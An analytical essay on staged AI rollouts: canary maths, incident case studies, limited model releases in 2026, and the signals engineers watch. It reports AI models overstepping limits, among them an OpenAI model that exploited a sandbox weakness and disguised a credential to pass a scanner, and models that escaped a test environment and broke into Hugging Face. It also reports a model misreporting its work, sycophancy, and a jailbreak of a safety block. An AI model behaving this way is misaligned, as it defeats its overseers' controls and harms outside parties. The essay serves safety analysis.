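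The formula also gives a minimum soak period. The table assumes that the share stays the same until the rollback, so each step has to last longer than n/(N·p) + D. At 1 percent, with signals a day late, the rollback comes 1.43 days after the start. If the schedule moves to 5 percent after one day, the canary harms 100 requests on the first day and 215 more before the rollback, for a total of 315 instead of 143.

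The calculation assumes steady traffic, a randomly chosen canary group and an equal chance of harm on every request. It also assumes that all harms are equally serious and that they end once traffic returns to the old model. Using the same n in every row makes the full release look better than it should, because engineers would have no baseline running beside it. The most important assumption is that somebody is measuring this harm, since otherwise the canary passes and the fault reaches everyone.

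In Google's simpler model, detection and rollback take about the same time with or without a canary, so harm is proportional to the canary's share of traffic. This assumption is reasonable for an application that fails one request in five, since a few dozen requests reveal the fault. It is too optimistic for slight losses of quality in a language model.

In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) fix the acceptable harm and calculate how large the next step may be. For each user on the new version, they compare the outcome with the one the old version would have given. R is the sum of these differences over all T stages, and it is negative if the new version does worse. The company chooses a loss limit B, also negative, and a small probability δ, and requires that P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ. Before each stage, an algorithm estimates the effect and its uncertainty from the data so far,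 then admits the largest group, up to half of the users, that keeps the risk of passing the limit within the risk allowed for that stage. If every stage is allowed the same risk, that risk is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), so a total risk of 5 percent over four stages allows about 1.3 percent at each.

The algorithm looks for the largest safe group because slower releases make users wait longer for improvements. Li and colleagues mention Apple's App Store, whose phased releases follow a fixed seven-day schedule. Their method instead speeds up the release after good results and stops it when the loss limit is used up. However, it can only count outcomes that the company measures, and it assumes that the version one user gets does not affect any other user.

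### Faults that a canary contains well

Canaries work best on faults that are frequent, which keeps n small, and that quickly affect something engineers measure, which keeps D short. The harm should also end when traffic returns to the old version. Crashes, timeouts, badly formatted output and a sudden wave of refusals usually meet these conditions. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Google owns Waze and was promoting a canary tool in the article, so the estimate is not independent. Even if it is accurate, three quarters of incidents would still need other safeguards.

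On 19 July 2024, a fault of this type reached customers of CrowdStrike, a security company, through a kind of update that it released without stages. The company's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The update released without stages was "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns that help the sensor recognise suspicious behaviour.

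CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February. Its definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first patterns of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. Four such patterns went out in March and April without trouble. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new patterns was also written for 21 values, so it approved this one. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

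CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. To repair the others, staff had to start Windows in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. They had to do this on every affected computer unless their administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the sensors were back online.

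Five of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis concern the code and its tests. The sixth is that each new pattern should have had a staged rollout. CrowdStrike has since added a canary test, followed by releases to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each. A canary would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because crashes are easy to see and these began soon after the file arrived. But if the first group had been 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 machines would still have needed repair.

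CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, since delaying a new pattern leaves customers open to the attack that the pattern describes. AI companies face a similar choice between releasing a change quickly and testing it first when they tighten a safety filter or correct a system prompt. But even a canary of a few minutes would catch a fault that crashes the machine.

### Faults that get past a canary

**Irreversible acts.** A rollback stops an agent from deleting more files but does not restore the files it has already deleted. A smaller canary only partly helps, because r·n stays the same. With the numbers above, an agent would do serious damage 43 times before the evidence was complete. Companies therefore need limits on individual actions, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes data or spends money. They also need to decide what happens to agents halfway through a task during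 a rollback, since stopping them may leave the work in a worse state than letting them finish.

**Shared data.** If the canary writes false information to a company's documents, the old version may read and repeat it, and comparing the two versions will not reveal the fault. For work that passes through several stages, Google advises processing each item entirely on the canary's machines or entirely on the baseline's.

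Some faults appear only when the new version runs on enough machines. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a monitoring service that made every machine in a cluster send expensive requests to the cluster's control system. The service had caused no trouble in a test cluster, but the load grew with the size of the cluster. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that stored network addresses kept services running for up to 20 minutes after the control systems failed, so the failure could go unnoticed for much of the 29-minute rollout. Engineers found the cause at 3:16 p.m., just as customers began to notice. They could not simply remove the new service, because that required the control systems it had overloaded, and full recovery took until 7:38 p.m. Running the service for longer on one large cluster first would probably have revealed the fault before it reached the others.

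**Effects between users.** A canary can miss harms that depend on how many people use the same model. For example, if a model gives every job applicant much the same cover letter, employers will barely notice when 1 percent of users have it, but the letters will stop helping anyone when everyone does. Each answer may look fine to a grader, and the canary group may even do better than the baseline. Li and colleagues' assumption that users don't affect each other does not hold in this case.

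**Slow harms.** Monitoring a canary for one or two days can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or worse at their jobs over several months. A company can keep a small random group on the old version long after the release and compare the two groups later, but by then most users will have had months of exposure. Even harms that appear within days can reach all users before the company withdraws the model, as happened with an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

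**Missing groups and conditions.** Suppose that 0.1 percent of the service's 10 million daily requests are in Icelandic. A 1 percent canary would receive 100 of these a day and need 430 days to collect 43,000. Engineers could collect that many in about nine days by sending half of the Icelandic traffic to the new version, but only if they had thought to test Icelandic separately.

A canary can also miss a fault that is triggered only later. In May 2025, Google released a new quota check for its cloud services region by region. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the faulty code never ran during this rollout because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it. That change came on 12 June, and errors spread across Google Cloud and Google Workspace. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* notes that users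 also reported outages at Spotify and Discord. An AI company could make the same mistake by keeping a tool switched off during the canary and letting customers enable it weeks later.

### Why developers cannot roll back released weights

Rollback depends on a router that the company controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people store the files on their own machines and can run, change and share them. The developer can delete the original download, but existing copies remain. CrowdStrike faced a similar problem with computers that had already received its faulty file, but its customers worked to remove the fault, while someone who values a model for a dangerous ability may want to keep it.

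In the formula, D has no upper limit for these copies. The developer also sees few of the requests they receive, so it may never collect the evidence that a canary would have supplied. It can publish a corrected model, and many users will gladly switch if the correction fixes an ordinary fault. If it removes a dangerous ability, the users who switch will mainly be those who were not misusing that ability.

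A developer can still run a canary before releasing a model's weights, by first serving the model from its own machines for a soak period. This should expose common faults in normal use. It can't show what people will do once they have the weights and can train away the model's safeguards, so the developer has to test for that before release.

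## Giving a new model to selected users first

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a weaker version, because a developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. GPT-2 was a language model that wrote plausible continuations of whatever text a user typed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* and released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

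OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. It also gave the larger versions to a few research groups before the public. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's texts, which the company considered too few to rely on the detector alone. It released the full model anyway, having "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

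This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, which showed that a developer can withhold an ability only until somebody else builds it. No visible wave of fake news followed, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

### The stages and what they are for

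OpenAI and Anthropic now serve their strongest models from their own machines, so they can withdraw access after granting it. Employees usually get a model first, followed by vetted organisations, paying users and finally everyone.

Besides catching faults, staged access to a powerful model has three aims. The first is to give defenders time. A model that finds software flaws helps both the software's maintainers and its attackers, and maintainers who get it first can repair some flaws before attackers find them. The second is to test safeguards on real work, including by checking whether they block legitimate requests. The third is to limit misuse, since a company can verify the identity of a few dozen customers, monitor what they do and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

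OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) links these precautions to a model's abilities. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. It may adjust these requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly and establish, by its own assessment, that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* paraphrases this as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does, which is broader than what the clause allows.

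### Four limited releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to the members of Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software blog, he thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

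Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that it had blocked from doing cybersecurity work. Fable 5 had much the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so the safety of the release depended on the block. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably do that and shut off both models for everyone, as The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the block. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Anthropic released newer versions of both models on 9 November.

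**GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 series in late June 2026 and, at the government's request, first gave access to about 20 organisations. All were based in the United States, though their employees abroad could also use the models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, a Bloomberg report, says that the government had approved the partners' names. OpenAI, as quoted by Engadget, said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which, unlike approval, does not imply that officials could have refused a partner.

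Before the preview, OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. It expected to release the series widely "in the coming weeks", and by October even free users of ChatGPT had the smallest model, Luna. The preview seems to have been more a political arrangement than an experiment, because the schedule depended at least as much on talks with the government as on what the 20 partners might find.

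On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this level covers models that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before release. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

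OpenAI therefore went ahead because it trusted its safeguards, even though the tests had confirmed the danger. 80,000 Hours says testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That summary is second-hand, but it is close to Apollo Research's own verdict that its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says that the model fell short at staying within the scope of what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what work it had done. Jain also describes a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that tries harder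 to get past obstacles may also get past ones that someone put there on purpose.

OpenAI held back only the largest model. Its website lists the release of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, with "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price, and of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. Vetting users more carefully would not have solved the problem, because the obstacle was GPT-6.1 Astra's own conduct rather than misuse, which was the main worry with the other three models.

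### Why selected users are a poor sample

A preview with 20 organisations produces too little evidence to rule out even fairly common problems. If a fault would seriously affect one organisation in 20, and OpenAI had picked its partners at random, the chance that none of them met the fault would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If none of n randomly chosen organisations has an incident, we can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only fault rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14 percent for n = 20. Even millions of requests from one partner add little evidence, because they come from similar work.

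Developers also don't choose partners at random, and a larger preview does not cure this. Let w_g be the share of future traffic that comes from group g, and r_g the rate at which the model fails for that group. The failure rate after full release is then

r = Σ w_g · r_g

A preview among specialists measures the failure rate r_g for specialists only. If they make up 2 percent of future traffic and see one failure in 10,000 requests, while everyone else would see one in 500, the overall failure rate will be about 20 times what the preview showed. Pollsters correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but a developer can't do that for a group that is missing from the preview.

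The people left out of an early release are often those whom a fault would hurt most. A security engineer who asks a model to repair a program can read the code and check the model's claims. Someone who can't program has to trust the model's summary, so a model that misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, is a bigger danger to them. Specialists also write precise instructions and know which tasks a model is bad at, and few of them will ask it about a rash or confide in it every evening for months.

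Employees are even less typical. FeatBit's *Rollout Patterns*, a guide from a company that sells release software, calls testing with them the cheapest check available because they understand the product and can explain what is wrong with it. It suggests one or two days of internal use to catch obvious faults, but warns that this doesn't replace statistical testing. People who know a product well also work round its faults without thinking to report them.

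For some purposes, a skilled sample is better than a random one. Twenty teams of security specialists will probably learn more about a model's ability to find software flaws than 20 million ordinary users would. But they are poorly suited to testing the safeguards on the public version. The Glasswing partners had permission to use Mythos for security work, so they had no reason to try to bypass the block that Anthropic later put on Fable 5. People who did have a reason arrived when Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had to withdraw it soon afterwards. A preview meant to test a safeguard should include people the company pays to break it, using the version the public will get.

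Time also limits what outside testers can find. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The longest access miclchen found for a recent model was for GPT-5 in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received the model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks actively evaluating it.

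### Employees as the first users

Employees can use a new model in ways that no customer can. They connect it to the company's code and internal messages, and some use versions without safeguards. OpenAI's July report, much of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, describes what went wrong at this stage with the long-running model whose internal use the company paused in 2026. In one trial, the company had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service, but the task's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the task's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and published the results. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it.

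OpenAI had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, so staff noticed the behaviour and paused access. They restored access under continued monitoring after strengthening the model and its safeguards. But the code had already been published, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest built on it, including one by a model from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour, but he doubted the remedy. He argued that a trial that reveals an underlying tendency to evade restrictions is useful, but that patching each new evasion only delays the problem. OpenAI could fairly reply that no one yet knows how to remove such a tendency reliably, so monitoring is the best protection available. That may be true, but it is also a reason to give the next model less access.

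The day after that report, OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual safeguards, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a plane on a test flight crashing into people who were never passengers. The article also describes quieter dangers, such as an employee misusing a model that has no safeguards, or a model that helps build its successor spoiling experiments in ways that look like ordinary mistakes.

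METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) agreed that tests before release prevent many harms, but objected to treating an unreleased model as completely safe. Staff may misuse the model, it may act against its developer's wishes, and thieves may steal its weights. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to spend more on security throughout development.

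OpenAI has moved toward staged access within the company, applied to workloads instead of customers. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its strongest models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then restored access one workload at a time, giving safety and alignment research priority in the move to secure environments. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

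OpenAI's post of 18 November divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff must complete a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, OpenAI depends more at this stage on the model's alignment, system-level protections, and real-time monitoring for data leaks and attempts to bypass security. The move from research to internal use may be riskier than the public launch, because the model gains extensive access while few people outside the company know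 it exists.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim they will examine is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

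### Waiting periods

A company can also delay some internal uses of a model for a fixed time. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try this with every new model that advances the state of the art. For 14 days after training ends, the company will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the essay, adds that staff may still use the model for security and safety research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally.

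The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with decreasing human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each model before it helps make another. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before internal use begins and a wait of 60 to 90 days after any large advance, which a regulator could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. It is also half as long as the 20 business days, or four weeks, in the EU's code. Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

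Waiting is useful only if problems show up in the meantime. The engineer Marc Brooker (2022) points out that pausing between the steps of a software release assumes that faults become visible some time after deployment, and that this time is short enough for the pause to catch many of them. Suppose a fault takes 30 days on average to become visible and has the same chance of appearing each day until it does. The chance of seeing it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/30), or 37 percent for 14 days, 86 percent for 60 and 95 percent for 90. If the average is 180 days, the figures fall to 7, 28 and 39 percent.

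Even these figures hold only if people use the model normally, as they would in a soak period. During Anthropic's wait, staff may use it only for permitted work. This may expose faults that appear in safety research, but most of those that appear when the model designs training runs will emerge only after the wait. A wait works better if the company runs planned tests during it, including closely watched trials of the uses it is postponing.

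Anna Wang has proposed a fixed waiting period before a company starts to use a new model internally. This rule would cover more than Anthropic's trial does, but it would have to specify when the period begins, because companies save usable versions of a model throughout training and an employee could start using one weeks before training officially ends. It would also have to define a new model, or a company could make many small upgrades that never count as one. Safety researchers need access during the wait, but some of their work, such as building better tools for finding errors in training code, also helps capabilities work. The period would also end on schedule even if tests had gone badly, unless somebody had the power to extend it.

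Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei announced another delay, which moved the training of the company's next model from November to January, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. It accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

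### The dispute over restricted access

OpenAI objected to the government's part in the GPT-5.6 preview, saying that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Most defenders are not included in such previews. A hospital in Portugal or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software faces the same attackers as a large American bank, but a preview for 20 companies in the United States helps them only when a partner repairs software they also use. This indirect help can be large if the partners maintain operating systems and browsers, which is a good argument for choosing partners by how many people depend on their software.

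A short head start for some defenders is still better than releasing the model to everyone at once if attackers would otherwise exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them. The advantage shrinks as the preview goes on, because the partners will have fixed the easiest flaws while everyone else still lacks the tool. It disappears once a rival releases a comparable model. Unequal access is therefore easier to justify for weeks than indefinitely, except for abilities so dangerous that the public should not have them at all.

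The way companies choose partners is harder to justify. OpenAI did not disclose the names of the organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6*. Lauren McHugh Olende, who works on open AI at IBM, pointed out in a discussion the company published that the group was small and largely undisclosed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a published list to decide whose accounts to steal. But a company could publish its selection criteria, the number of partners in each sector and country, and the number of organisations it rejected, all without naming anyone. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it chose partners for their security work or for their spending, and they can't judge how strong the evidence is from a preview with no reported problems.

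Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argued in the same discussion for the opposite policy of releasing everything, so that everybody can discover the true problems and developers can fix them. Far more people would look for faults, including the ordinary users who are missing from a preview. This argument is strong for faults that a developer can repair, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 supports it, because it came to light only after release. The argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities, because people may discover that a model can help someone attack a power station only when an attack happens.

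AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release may be a mistake unless the company also delays development and internal use. The post gives Mythos and Fable as examples. While the public waits, the developer can keep using its best model to build a better one, and people outside know less and less about what the strongest systems can do. A delay that looks cautious to customers may do little about dangers that begin inside the company, and it gives the developer a private advantage. Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses a small part of this problem, because the company also gives up its own most valuable use of the model for those two weeks.

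## The signals watched during a rollout

Once a new model reaches ordinary users, staff can read only a tiny fraction of its conversations, so they rely on measurements to decide whether to continue the rollout. Before chatbots were common, Arnold, Boston and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* that canary releases and A/B tests can trigger a rollback reliably only if engineers have a meaningful signal of quality, and that for many models they don't have one.

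The table lists the main signals from roughly the fastest to the slowest.

| Signal | How engineers compute it | When it arrives | What it misses | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and latency | Failed requests as a share of all requests; the time within which 95 percent of answers arrive | Seconds to minutes | Wrong answers that arrive on time | A model that reasons less looks faster |
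| Form of the output | Average length; shares of refusals, broken formats and unexpected characters | Minutes | Well-formed nonsense | Fewer refusals may mean more help or less care |
| Tool calls | Calls per task; success rate for each tool | Minutes to hours | Successful calls that the user did not want | A model that gives up early makes few failed calls |
| Votes, retries and abandonment | Thumbs-up as a share of all votes; shares of answers regenerated and conversations dropped | Hours to days | Faults that users can't see | Users may reward flattery |
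| Grades from another model | Share of sampled answers that meet written criteria | Hours | Anything the criteria leave out | The grader may have the same blind spots as the model |
| Safety classifiers | Share of conversations flagged in each category | Hours | Harms that have no category | False alarms can hide a change in a rare harm |
| Expert judgment | Specialists use the model and describe what they notice | Days | Rare faults | Testers may mistake an unfamiliar style for a fault |
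| Delayed outcomes | Complaints, cancellations, surveys and long studies | Weeks to months | Harms that nobody reports | Other things change in the meantime |

### Errors, format and tool calls

Simple code can check the form of every answer the canary gives. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* roughly estimates that exact-match checks cost about one cent per thousand answers and take seconds, while human evaluation costs more than $1,000 and takes days. Unexpected characters are an especially clear sign of a fault, because a few letters of another alphabet rarely belong in the middle of an English sentence.

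The average length of a model's answers may not change if a new version gives longer answers to easy questions and shorter ones to hard questions, so engineers have to compare answers to similar requests. Refusals are also hard to count, because code that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss a model that politely answers a different question.

For agents, engineers can track how often calls to each tool succeed. That rate would not have exposed the "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do arithmetic, because those calls succeeded. Counting the browser's uses by type might have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to separate arithmetic from searches.

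### Votes, retries and abandonment

Users' behaviour seems closer to what a company wants to know, but it is often ambiguous. Someone who asks for a second poem may have disliked the first or may just want another. A user who leaves after one reply may have given up or got what they needed. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they stay, but a record of when they left can't show whether they did it.

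Votes are more explicit, but few people cast them and their reasons vary. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks most thumbs-down votes come from frustration and wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

There is good evidence that votes can favour harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for conversations in which the model might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over the user's decisions. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up votes than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Users may therefore approve of harmful answers unless they recognise the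 harm. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, and people who vote may not be typical.

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively, avoid the first of these problems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that in the version later published in *Science*, 13 percent more users were likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the other. These are stated intentions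 after a single session, so they don't show how people would behave over months.

### Grades from models and safety classifiers

A second model can grade a sample of answers against written criteria. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a typical correlation with human judgment of 0.70 to 0.85 and a typical cost of $10 to $50 per thousand answers, though both vary with the task.

Cheng and colleagues used such a grader to measure sycophancy. Their "action endorsement rate" is the share of answers that explicitly approve of what the user did, out of all those that explicitly approve or disapprove. They tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The rate leaves out neutral answers, and on a separate set of 3,027 requests for advice, the median model gave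 only 885 answers that counted. A new version could therefore become more flattering in tone, or accept more of its users' assumptions, without much change in the rate. The researchers recognised this problem and got similar results when they also counted implicit approval.

Safety classifiers sort conversations into categories of harm, and they can make odd mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* describes a classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them. It also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse relationship.

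Even an accurate classifier can hide a large change in a rare harm. Suppose the harm occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, and the classifier flags 90 percent of these and 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.09 percent of all conversations. If the new version doubles the rate of harm to 0.2 percent, the flagged share rises only to about 1.18 percent, an increase of 8 percent. People or a better grader therefore need to check a sample of the flagged conversations.

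### Delayed outcomes

Some harms show up only when researchers follow people over time. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied another 981 people for a month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely people may use it more, but it is a good reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of quality.

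Companies can miss such harms during a rollout because they aren't looking for them, not only because the test group is small. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, one percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include about 5,600 such people. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

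### Measuring how far two versions differ

Engineers can also look for changes without deciding in advance which faults to look for. They give both versions the same fixed prompts many times and measure the distance between the two sets of answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes two common measures of this distance. Its experiments compare different prompts on one model, but the same formulas work for comparing two versions on one prompt.

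Take an invented example. A user writes, "I read my friend's private messages and now she won't speak to me. Was I wrong?" Engineers collect 200 answers from each version and group them by meaning:

| Answer | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| You were wrong | 100 (50%) | 40 (20%) |
| You were both partly at fault | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| You were right | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |

If p_i and q_i are the shares of answer i in the old and new versions, the total variation distance is

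D_TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i| = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Here, 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each version with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

In this example m is (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) and the result is about 0.12. Like the total variation distance, the divergence runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to answers that were previously rare or absent, which makes it useful for noticing a new kind of answer. If one of two possible answers rises from 40 to 50 percent, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the divergence is about 0.007. If it rises from 0 to 10 percent, the distance is still 0.10 but the divergence is 0.052.

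Chance alone produces some distance between samples. Two samples of 200 answers from the old version would differ by about 0.05 on average, and two samples of 50 by about 0.10. Engineers can check this by sampling the old version twice and comparing the samples.

How responses are grouped matters at least as much as the formula used to score them. In one experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model 50 times to name the best album ever in 20 words and explain why. It produced 36 different texts but always named the same album, so comparing the raw texts would have shown variety even though the recommendation never changed. In another experiment, the model sometimes gave a wrong credit rating and then corrected it, so its score depended on whether the researchers counted the first rating or the whole answer.

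A large distance does not prove a regression. In the example, the distance would be the same if the old version had given the flattering answers and the new one had stopped. A small average distance is also only weak evidence that nothing got worse, because a change of 0.30 on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.003 to the average. Someone still has to look at the prompts whose answers changed most and decide which answers are better.

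### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these signals when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update still made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

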